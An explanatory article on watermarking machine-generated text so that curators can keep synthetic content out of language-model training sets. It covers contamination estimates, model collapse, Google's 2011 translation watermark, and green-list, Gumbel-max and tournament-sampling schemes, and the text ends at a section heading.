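# Watermarking generated content to keep synthetic and human data apart in training sets

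## Why builders of training sets want to tell synthetic from human content

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or video after training on a very large collection of examples. For language models, most of those examples come from the public web, which now holds a great deal of text written by other language models, usually unlabeled. One proposed remedy is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal embedded in content as a model generates it. Software can later detect the signal with the right *key*, the secret number that determines its pattern. If the companies that run generative models (the *providers*) watermarked their output, the people who select and filter training data (the *curators*) could look for the marks and decide what to do with each marked item.

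*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for the errors of the detection software. Since January 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. It is higher for English-only pages (33 percent) than for pages with no English (17 percent), and higher on .com sites (29.5 percent) than on .gov and .edu sites (about 6 percent). These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so the share of wholly synthetic pages is lower.

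### From a web crawl to a training set

Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published how they prepared its training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they extracted the readable text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, and got 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. They then removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents, leaving about 9.7 billion documents. Finally, they sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and chose how heavily to use each of the 480 groups. In one example they give, the worst 40 percent of a topic is dropped and the best 5 percent appears seven times.

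None of the steps Olmo's developers list for web text tests whether a person or a model wrote the page, although the snapshots run two years past the launch of ChatGPT. The classifier that grades quality could plausibly favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers, because of the examples of good and bad text it learns from. The developers followed the recipe of an earlier dataset, DCLM, and *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes that recipe as using model-written instruction data for the good examples and ordinary web pages for the bad ones.

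Training-data filters sometimes let even gibberish through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots held 36 such pages, and one of them turned up in FineWeb, a public training set built from those snapshots. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Letting through one page in 36 is a decent result, but nonsense is easy to catch. Code from a similar tool, Poison Fountain, was frequently defective but passed a reproduced filtering pipeline 93.6 percent of the time.

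A provenance check, a test of where an item came from, could run at more than one point in this pipeline. A check on a file's metadata has to run before extraction, which discards everything but the words. A watermark test can run on the extracted text, and its result can be one more score at the weighting stage, so the curator can drop a flagged page, use it less, or leave it alone. Dates also need care, because Olmo's developers kept only the most recently crawled copy of near-identical documents, so an essay that Common Crawl first archived in 2015 can enter the pool with a 2024 date.

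### How a rare word disappears

*Recursive training* means training each generation of models on data that includes the output of earlier generations. The worry is that this will cause *model collapse*, a loss of accuracy and variety that begins with rare cases.

A toy model shows how rare words can disappear when models train on other models' output. Suppose the model learns only how often each word occurs, and human writers use "heron" once in every thousand words. If the model trains on 1,000 words of human text, the chance that "heron" is missing from that sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, the model assigns the word a frequency of zero and never generates it. A second model trained only on the first one's output cannot learn the word, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

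If the word turns up once, its recorded frequency is again one in a thousand, so the next model has the same 37 percent chance of losing it. The chance that "heron" has vanished reaches about 53 percent by the second generation and about 84 percent by the tenth. Its frequency can also rise by chance, even from a low level, and the average over many repetitions of the experiment would not change. But once the frequency reaches zero, the word cannot return.

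Larger samples make losing a word less likely. With 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the first model misses "heron" less than once in 20,000 tries. Only fresh human text can restore a word once it is lost. If people wrote 100 of every 1,000 words in each new sample, a vanished "heron" would have roughly one chance in ten of returning at each generation. So a curator has reason to care how much human writing remains in the mix and which human writing a filter discards by mistake. A filter that mostly misjudges unusual prose would remove the material that recursive training loses first.

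Real language models do not assign zero probability to words missing from their training data, so they lose information more gradually, but in a similar order. *Context Collapse* (2026), summarising earlier research, separates an early stage, in which rare events drop out, from a late one, in which the output has narrowed and no longer reflects the structure of the original data. *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy* (Xing, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect in numerical data. When a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to 10,000 of its own samples, its centre drifts and its spread shrinks. The paper also finds that published studies disagree about how much harm follows when human data stays in the mix. While that question remains open, developers are already responding with data cleaning, watermarking, policies on synthetic data or, "in some cases, blissful ignorance", according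 to *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026).

### Watermarks, signed metadata and trained detectors

Watermarking requires the most from the provider, who has to add the signal during generation and then either share the key or run a detection service. Xing and colleagues note that companies are typically unwilling to share the technical details needed for detection. When a provider does cooperate, the curator gets a known error rate. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a watermark detector returns a p-value, which is the probability that unmarked content would show a pattern that strong by chance. Because the provider chose the pattern, that probability can often be guaranteed in advance, whereas other methods have to estimate it from samples of human writing.

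The watermark is weaker, however, where the model has little freedom in what to write next (low *entropy*), so computer code takes a weaker mark than a story does. Content has no watermark if it was made with a model that people run on their own machines, or by a provider who opts out. Editing can also gradually remove the mark. Xing and colleagues judge that current watermarks generally withstand everyday changes such as cropping and image compression, but they note that the literature has mostly overlooked whether a model's text is still synthetic after a person has thoroughly reworded it, and whether it would still contribute to model collapse. The second question matters more to a curator who wants to protect the next model.

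Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of how a file came about, attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include news organisations, makers of AI tools and social media platforms. A valid signature gives an assurance about the record, whereas a watermark gives only a probability. The provider must attach the record, and every site that hosts the file must preserve it. Anyone can remove it, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chat window. Susser and colleagues point out that, to deter removal, a checker would have to treat files without a signed record as suspicious, so human authors would need signed records too. It is hard to imagine meeting that requirement for a web archive going back to 2008.

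Trained detectors learn to recognize machine-written text from examples, so they work without the provider's help, but their error rates depend heavily on the text they are checking. Visokay and colleagues calibrated an open detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, nearly all of them written by humans, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them more than prose did. The detector caught only 36 percent of non-English machine text.

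Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, did better, flagging 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages and catching 71 percent of the same non-English texts. Its per-word price kept the researchers from running it on their full sample of 5.1 million pages, and a training set holds billions. *RAG Collapse* (2026) also describes detectors as easily fooled by unfamiliar models and less well studied on machine text that people have edited. On English pages today, a good commercial detector may well serve a curator better than a watermark that few providers apply. The longer-term argument for watermarks is that detecting them does not depend on machines continuing to write differently from people.

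### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a curator collects 1,000 new pages, 760 written by people and 240 by models. Half of the synthetic pages carry a watermark that the curator can check for. The detector finds 90% of the watermarked pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The curator discards every flagged page.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Real share (α) | Fraction of newly collected data that is human-made, before filtering | 76% |
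| Coverage | Share of synthetic content generated with a watermark the curator can check | 50% |
| False positive rate | Share of human-made items that the filter flags as synthetic | 1% (about 8 pages) |
| Miss rate | Share of all synthetic items that the filter lets through as human, whether they lost their mark or never had one | 55% (132 pages) |
| Purity | Fraction of the data kept after filtering that is human-made | 85% (752 of 884 pages) |

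The filter has raised the human fraction from 76 to 85 percent. A detector that found every mark would raise it only one more point, to 86. If every provider marked its output, the original, imperfect detector would raise it to 97. In this example, better detection helps very little until more providers take part.

An item without a watermark may still be synthetic. The curator keeps 884 pages that tested negative, and about one in seven of them is synthetic. Most of these synthetic pages never had a mark the curator could read, because the model added none or another company holds the key. A very low false positive rate does not prevent this, since it measures only how often human pages are wrongly flagged.

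### Using only older data

A cruder method is to ignore everything published since generative models became common. Visokay and colleagues treat crawls from before January 2022 as practically free of model text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a pool of pages from before 2023, and predicts that the synthetic fraction of Common Crawl will grow. The method requires no keys or cooperation. The resulting data is nearly free of synthetic text, though earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text, and machine translation is older still.

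A date cutoff also excludes all human writing published after it, so a model trained this way learns nothing about later events, discoveries or software. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports adding more recent code from newly released repositories, all of which a 2022 cutoff would exclude. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032, and a 2022 cutoff, which stops the supply from growing, can only bring that date closer.

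### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also train on synthetic data deliberately. After its main training, Olmo 3 went through a second stage on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 57 billion of them came from sources that its developers label as synthetic, such as invented mathematics problems and quiz questions built from Reddit threads. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens that a model produced by rephrasing existing documents. The pipeline combines them with original web data so that no model trains on synthetic text alone. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a model rewrote low-quality pages that filters had discarded, and mixing the rewritten text one to one with ordinary web text improved overall results.

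Here the developer knows which model produced the text and from what source, and sets the proportion. When Olmo's developers tested Nemotron, a published collection with several kinds of synthetic text, they kept its question-and-answer pairs and rejected the other four kinds, which did worse than natural web pages. They could not have made that comparison with unlabelled text from a crawl.

DeepSeek also considers more than origin when it filters text. It removes the output of weaker models and poor machine translation, which it regards as "implicit duplication" because such text mostly restates what the corpus already contains, but it is also laying the groundwork for large-scale synthetic data of its own. A curator with similar aims could use a watermark to identify text as a particular provider's output, then test whether text of that kind helps or harms the next model before deciding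 whether to delete it.

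## Google's 2011 watermark for keeping its own translations out of training data

Machine translation ran into the problem of synthetic training data a decade before chatbots did. The leading translation systems of 2011 were statistical and learned which phrases in one language correspond to which in another by counting them in *parallel* documents, which have the same content in two languages. Google collected these documents from the web, but many site owners were using free services such as Google Translate to translate their pages. A system could therefore be trained on its own earlier translations as if they were human work, which would reinforce its mistakes.

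Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, proposed a watermark to prevent this. Four of the five authors worked at Google. To gauge the problem, they searched the source code of parallel pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. In the three worst cases, pages with such plug-ins supplied 50.6 percent of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5 percent of the Hindi and 41.9 percent of the Galician. The figures cover only pages that already come in translated pairs. Curators can identify and drop pages with a plug-in by checking their code, so a watermark helps most with translations that someone has copied, tidied up and republished elsewhere.

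### Choosing among near-equal translations

A translation system can usually render a sentence in several acceptable ways. In the experiments, the system listed 100 candidate translations of each sentence. A *hash function*, a scrambling procedure, turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros (bits). The same sentence always gives the same string, but across different sentences the bits look like coin tosses. The system then output a candidate with more ones than zeros.

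Readers see an ordinary translation. The secret hash function serves as the key, so only its holder can detect the surplus. The system marks every translation, so outsiders cannot compare a marked version with an unmarked one.

To test a document, the detector hashes its sentences, joins the strings and counts the ones. If there are x ones among n bits, the p-value is the chance of getting at least x heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

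P(X ≥ x) = [C(n, x) + C(n, x+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x positions out of n. The detector flags the document if the p-value falls below a chosen threshold. Venugopal and colleagues used 0.05, so the detector should flag about 5 percent of unmarked documents by chance.

For a small example, suppose each hash has eight bits and the system has three equally good candidates.

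| Candidate | Hash | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting was moved to Monday. | 01001101 | 4 |
| The meeting has been moved to Monday. | 10110111 | 6 |
| They moved the meeting to Monday. | 00101001 | 3 |

The system publishes the second candidate. Eight fair coin tosses give six or more heads about 14 percent of the time, so this sentence alone is weak evidence. If the system always has three candidates, its published sentences will average about 5.2 ones. Five sentences give about 26 ones in 40 bits, a p-value of 4 percent, but roughly half of marked five-sentence texts would score lower and go undetected. Ten sentences give about 52 ones in 80 bits, a p-value of about 0.5 percent. At thirty sentences, the average length of the French test documents, the p-value is about two in a million.

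Unmarked text around a marked passage weakens the signal, an effect called *dilution*. If someone pastes those ten marked sentences into a page with thirty human-written sentences, the expected p-value rises to about 10 percent and the detector classifies the page as human-written.

### Edits and repeated phrases

Changing one word in a sentence gives it a completely new hash. To make the watermark more robust, Venugopal and colleagues also tried hashing every run of three, four or five consecutive words separately. A 20-word sentence contains 51 such runs, and replacing a word in the middle alters only 12 of them. They therefore expected most of the signal to survive light editing, but they did not test the detector on edited text. They offered no defence against a complete rewrite, arguing that it would either ruin the translation or be easy to spot. That was a fair assumption in 2011,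 but a language model can now reword a whole page fluently.

Hashing short pieces can cause false positives. The word "the" always produces the same bits, so a human document that repeats it hundreds of times can have a surplus of ones by accident. When the researchers included single words, the false positive rate was far above the chosen 5 percent. Using runs of three to five words, which repeat less often, brought the rate close to 5 percent. So the error guarantee that Susser and colleagues describe for watermarks holds only if the pieces being counted behave like independent coin tosses, and a curator has to check that on real human text.

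Word runs also give the system less choice, because rival translations of a sentence share most of their wording and therefore most of their bits. A Google patent on the method, *Watermarking of structured results and watermark generation*, filed in 2011 and granted in 2014, suggests getting around this by accepting candidates with a surplus of either ones or zeros, then testing whether the individual sentences are unusually lopsided. The computation needed for the exact test grows exponentially with the number of sentences, but it can stop early once the running total passes the threshold.

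### Detection rates and the cost in quality

A candidate with a strong mark may be a worse translation. The system therefore scored each candidate as λ × gain − (1 − λ) × loss, where gain measures the strength of the mark, loss measures the drop in quality from the top-ranked candidate, and λ sets the balance. The researchers measured the overall drop in translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. They were willing to lose 0.2 points. Without the watermark, the French system scored 26.45.

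Within that limit, and with whole sentences hashed, the detector found 85 percent of the marked text in French and over 90 percent in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Hashing runs of words instead lowered detection in all four languages, to 77 percent in French, and the largest drop was in Turkish. These rates weight each document by its word count, so missing a short page barely affects them.

| Translated into | Average words per document | False positives, whole sentences | False positives, word runs |
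|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 223 | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| French | 349 | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 141 | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 101 | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Elsewhere in their paper, Venugopal and colleagues give a false positive rate of 4.7 percent for French word runs, and they do not explain the difference. Either figure is tolerable for a language where half the parallel pages are machine-translated. If only one page in twenty is, a filter that catches 80 percent of machine-translated pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones would discard more human pages than machine-translated ones (about 48 against 40 in every thousand). A stricter threshold would fix that but would miss more short documents.

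### Did filtering improve the next translator?

Venugopal and colleagues did not train a new system on the filtered data, so they did not measure how much the filter would have helped. The best evidence from the time comes from Microsoft, where Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis trained a classifier to recognize machine-translated pages from their wording, layout and web addresses (*MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, 2011). For English–Latvian, they added the million best-ranked sentence pairs to a trusted core of human translations. The resulting system beat one trained with all 2.7 million web pairs by 0.4 BLEU points on a mixed test set.

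On news articles, a random selection of web pairs did better than the same number of the filter's top-ranked pairs in every language pair Rarrick and colleagues tested. They suspected that the classifier favoured subjects with many professional translations, such as software, and kept pages that repeated the same vocabulary. Some of the discarded pages contained words the system could not learn elsewhere. When they put back low-ranked sentences with rare words, English–Romanian improved on the unfiltered system by 0.54 points on news, but the other language pairs did not improve.

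A watermark would avoid some of this, because its false alarms depend mostly on an arbitrary hash and much less on a page's subject or style. Filtering by watermark would still discard machine translations that contained useful words.

Antonova and Misyurev (2011) of the Russian search company Yandex found in *Building a Web-based parallel corpus and filtering out machine-translated text* that 25 to 35 percent of their mined Russian–English text was machine-translated. They measured how closely a translation program could reproduce each page's wording and rejected the pages it matched too well. At one setting, the filter kept 90 percent of the human sentences, and 94 percent of what it kept was human. The 10 percent loss of human text was about twice what Google's threshold allowed for, but the filter needed no key and could catch translations from any company's statistical system.

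### One company as provider and curator

Google's position in 2011 suited a watermark unusually well. It ran the translation service and assembled the training data, so it could mark every output without sharing the key. It needed to recognize only its own translations, which were the most likely to feed its own errors back to it. Website owners had little reason to remove a mark they did not know about. Google Translate was one of a few free services, so it plausibly produced much of the contamination, although Venugopal and colleagues do not report how many of the plug-ins they found were Google's.

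Filtering by Google's watermark helps less when other systems produced some of the translations. Suppose half of 1,000 parallel pages are machine-translated, and a detector finds 80 percent of marked pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If Google made all the machine translations, filtering raises the human share from 50 to 83 percent. If Google made only half of them, the share rises to 61 percent. Even in 2011, Microsoft's Bing and free toolkits such as Moses were producing translations without Google's mark.

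There is no public record that Google used this watermark in Google Translate. The paper reports experiments, and the patent describes ways the method could work. Google did put a separate, visible label on some translations. In the forum thread *Document Translation*, Sydnor (2022) asked how to remove the words "Machine Translated by Google" from documents translated through the paid service, and learned that the label was an attribution requirement. A curator can search for such a label, but, like signed metadata, it is easily lost in copying.

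Most of Google's advantages are missing on today's web. Generated text now comes from many companies, each with its own key, and from open models that often add no mark. In *What AI Watermarking Means for Automatic Translation*, Savenkov, who runs a translation-software company, describes commercial translation as a chain in which one vendor's model translates and another's corrects terminology and tone, so the finished text may not carry the translator's mark. Savenkov also puts a typical segment at 20 to 60 tokens, with glossaries fixing much of the wording, which leaves little room for a watermark. A large provider can still filter out its own output, as Google planned, using watermarks designed for language models.

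### How much of the web is machine-translated

No one has a reliable figure for how much of the whole web is machine-translated. In 2011 Rarrick and colleagues published estimates from an earlier internal Microsoft study, which covered all pages in a language, not only those with a counterpart in another language. By those estimates, machine translation produced about half of the Lithuanian and Latvian web, 47 percent of the Romanian web and 12 percent of the Estonian web.

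The most widely cited later work is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues. They took sentences that earlier researchers had matched across languages in Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and grouped those that translate each other. This produced 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, of which 57.1 percent belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. That percentage covers only sentences that have a translation (9.4 percent of English sentences did, and 17.5 percent of French), and some of those are human work, so it does not measure the machine-translated share of the web.

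The evidence for machine translation is indirect. Across eight language directions, an automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences found in two languages and 68.3 for those found in eight or more. The widely translated sentences were also shorter and more predictable. When Thompson and colleagues traced a sample to its sources, they mostly found shallow English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. Sentences in the ten smallest languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. The researchers conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in small languages and a large fraction of all web text in those languages. That seems well supported, though they did not classify individual sentences and so give no percentage. The pattern could also be used to filter training data, since text that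 appears in eight languages is suspect even without a watermark.

Newer evidence is patchier. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports a manual check of web documents in 22 languages, in which reviewers judged about 10 percent unnatural on average and up to 30 percent in some languages. Machine translation is only one possible cause. Wikipedia, which curators often treat as a high-quality source, also contains machine-translated text. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, began by deleting almost all of it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

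Some curators now deliberately add machine translations to training data because small languages have so little text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) translated about 28 billion tokens of educational English web pages into 36 languages, producing around a trillion tokens, and made another 2.3 trillion from a second English collection. It reports encouraging early tests with small models but recommends larger studies of the risks. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is another trillion-token set covering 36 languages.

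Machine translation is still hard to recognize without a watermark. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three large language models from 2025 to label English sentences as human or machine translations. Given no examples, the models caught only 14 to 30 percent of the machine translations. Smaller classifiers trained for the task did well on output from the translation systems they were trained on, but missed far more from unfamiliar systems. Detection was easier with longer passages and poorer translations.

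## Text watermarks: green lists, keyed sampling and tournament sampling

Google's 2011 watermark chose among finished translations of a sentence. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so a watermark can act at many more points. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (often 50,000 or more), and software draws one at random. The main text watermarks change only this draw. A detector needs the text, the key and the same method of cutting text into tokens, but it doesn't need to run the model, so checking a whole crawl is practical.

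### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, gave the removal of synthetic text from training data as one of their motives. Their method repeats four steps for every new token:

1. Combine the preceding token with the key to get a seed for a random number generator.
2. Use the seed to pick a fraction γ of the vocabulary. These tokens are "green" and the rest are "red".
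3. Multiply the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, e^δ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Draw the next token from the new probabilities.

The green list changes with the preceding token, so a word that gets a boost after "the" may get none after "a". A later paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), describes a general version of this scheme in which the seed depends on the last h tokens.

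With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "late" and "delayed" are equally likely and only "late" is green, the chance of "late" rises from 50 to 88 percent. The boost has little effect where the model is nearly certain, and a red token that started at 99 percent still has a probability of at least 93 percent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered banning red tokens, but a model then could not write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" was red.

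The detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. A person who writes without knowing the lists will land on green a fraction γ of the time. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count expected by chance. Suppose γ = 0.25 and a model writes 200 tokens, of which 80 are green. Chance would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z = (80 − 50) / 6.1 = 4.9. Unmarked text scores that high about once in two million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag anything above z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

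The tests used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to write 200-token continuations of news articles. With δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4 percent of the marked texts when half the vocabulary was green and 99.4 percent when a quarter was. With δ = 1, it caught 77 percent and 73 percent, respectively. In each run, it flagged none of the roughly 500 human texts. That sample is far too small to confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000, so at this point only theory supported the low false positive rate.

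### Keyed sampling

Green lists distort the model's probabilities, and a stronger watermark distorts them more. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Scott Aaronson described a watermark, now called Gumbel-max, that leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. Aaronson was then working at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype.

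The key and the last few tokens together produce a number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If p is the probability that the model gives a token, the software chooses the token with the largest value of R^(1/p). Suppose a sentence begins "The train was" and the model leaves three options:

| Next word | Probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
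|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| full | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| empty | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The software writes "full". "Late" was more probable but drew a low number.

Averaged over all possible keys, this rule picks each word with exactly the probability the model gave it. The rule can be pictured as giving every word an alarm clock that rings at random moments, at an average rate of p times a minute for a word with probability p, and picking the word whose clock rings first. A clock's chance of ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are probabilities and sum to one, so that chance is p.

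The watermark picks each token by the same race. If R is uniformly random, −ln(R)/p has the same distribution as the ringing time of a clock with rate p, and the token with the largest R^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(R)/p. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the full proof and credits it to Aaronson and Kirchner.

To test a text, the detector recomputes R for each token that appears in it and adds up the scores:

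S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

Winning tokens tend to have high values of R, which make −ln(1 − R) large. In unmarked text R is uniform, so each term averages 1 and the total over T tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T. The detector can use this distribution to compute an exact p-value. A 200-token human text should score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, and should exceed 262 about as rarely as it would exceed z = 4 in the green-list test.

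The proof in *TextSeal* also gives the average score of a marked token, which is the harmonic number of 1/p if the token had probability p. A token that was certain averages 1, the same as human text, so all of the evidence comes from places where the model had a choice. The average is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, for a choice among four.

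Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens from the prototype gave a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would switch to a competitor without watermarks, according to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*. With one key, the method always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so a user who asks for another version gets an identical one.

### Tournament sampling

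Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some true randomness when it picks each token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses it to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round, as if by coin toss. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score for that round advances from each pair, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

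In their experiments Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the effect of each round directly. Let g be a token's score in the round, and let q be the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. A round then changes the token's probability from p to

p × (1 + g − q)

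Tokens that score 1 become more likely, at the expense of tokens that score 0. Since each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, g and q both average one half over all possible seeds, so the factor averages 1 and each token keeps its original probability on average. This holds only when each match has two candidates. Matches with more candidates leave a stronger watermark but distort the text.

Three rounds with the same three words might go like this:

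| Word | Scores in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Model's probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 25% | 33% | 13% |
| full | 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 45% | 59% | 83% |
| empty | 1, 0, 0 | 20% | 30% | 9% | 4% |

Each tournament round leaves less choice of tokens for the next, and little remains after three rounds, so each extra round adds less evidence of the watermark than the one before.

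The simplest detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text over all the rounds. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of marked and unmarked text, and used it for their main results.

Before adopting the watermark in its Gemini chatbot, Google tested it on users. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unmarked one, and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, both well within chance. Few users rate answers, so this is an imprecise measure. But a smaller study, in which people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no difference in quality.

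Google and Meta disagree about which method is easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues at Google found that tournament sampling beat Gumbel-max at equal text length, especially when the model's output was predictable. Sander and colleagues at Meta report that their own version of Gumbel-max beat SynthID-Text. Each company chose its own test settings. Google used 30 tournament rounds and the trained detector, while Meta used 10 rounds in most tests and replaced the trained detector with a plain statistical test. Meta argued that the trained detector doesn't guarantee a false positive rate and performs much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Even in Meta's tests, SynthID-Text and ordinary Gumbel-max were almost equally detectable on mathematical reasoning.

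A curator probably has more reason to care about the false positive rate than about how the schemes rank. Google's main comparisons set the threshold so that 1 percent of human answers would be flagged as watermarked. At that rate, a curator filtering 3 billion human web pages would discard 30 million of them.

### Code, facts and short answers

All of these methods need much longer text as the model's entropy (its uncertainty) falls. With Gumbel-max, for example, if every token is a choice between two equally likely words, each token scores 0.5 more than chance on average. After T tokens the surplus is 0.5T and the standard deviation is √T, so the surplus reaches four standard deviations at about 64 tokens.

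If only one token in ten of a computer program offers such a choice, and the rules of the language fix the rest, the average surplus falls to 0.05 per token. The free tokens might be variable names or words in comments. The program then needs about 6,400 tokens to reach the same level, so a tenth as many choices requires a hundred times the length. Factual answers have the same problem, since a model cannot swap one date or surname for another.

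For green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of green tokens, which rises with the model's freedom of choice. They measure this freedom by *spike entropy*, which is low when one token dominates. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, a 200-token text contains on average at least 176 × S green tokens, where S is its average spike entropy. At the lowest possible value, S = 0.57, the bound is 100, the number expected by chance. A text needs 129 green tokens to cross z = 4. Their news texts averaged S = 0.81, which gives a bound of 142, and contained 159.5 green tokens on average.

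Two of the texts that the detector missed are examples of low-entropy text. One was an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, which scored z = 2.4. The other, which scored z = −1.1, was an interview about a sports team that the model had reproduced almost word for word from memory. Missing memorized text like this should do a curator little harm, because a person wrote almost all of it. But a watermark filter will also let through a larger share of machine-written code and lists of facts than of machine-written essays, so the synthetic text that remains after filtering will lean towards code, reference material and very short pages.

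### Repeated phrases

As in Google's 2011 experiments, repetition can cause false positives, because repeated phrases are not statistically independent. If the seed depends only on the preceding token, "Obama" after "Barack" is either always green or always red.

Suppose a human-written product page has 400 tokens and repeats one two-token name 50 times. With γ = 0.25, the second token of the name has a one-in-four chance of being green after the first. If it is, all 50 of its occurrences are green, the other 350 tokens add about 88 green tokens on average, and a typical page scores z = 4.3. Some of these pages still score below the threshold of 4 by chance, so the test would wrongly flag about one in six of all such pages, when it should flag only 3 in 100,000.

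Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose that the detector count each repeated phrase only once, and Sander and colleagues likewise count each combination of context and token once. A curator whose detector leaves out this step would wrongly discard some pages, mostly those with menus, specifications, song lyrics or legal boilerplate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggest basing the seed on more preceding tokens, since longer sequences recur less often, but one edited word then changes the seed for several tokens after it.

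Repetition also causes problems during generation. If the same few tokens recur, Gumbel-max gets the same random numbers again and can fall into a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by keeping a list of the four-token sequences it has already used in a response. When one recurs, it samples the next token in the ordinary way, without a watermark.

### Marked passages in longer documents

If someone pastes the 200 tokens that scored z = 4.9 into a document with 1,800 tokens of human writing, the human part contributes about 450 green tokens. The document then has 530 green tokens, compared with the 500 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 19.4, so z drops to 1.55 and the detector classifies the document as human.

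Dilution affects Google's translation watermark in the same way. When a marked passage makes up a fraction f of a document, its z-score is multiplied by √f. In this example, as few as 100 human tokens would lower the score to 4. Lowering the threshold to 1.55 would not help much, since about 6 percent of human documents score that high by chance, and roughly half of documents like this one would still score below it.

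This is a serious limit for web data because a page often combines an article with comments, quotations and navigation text, and people paste chatbot paragraphs into their own drafts. A curator could test each paragraph separately, but many paragraphs are too short to give a clear result, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### False positives across billions of pages

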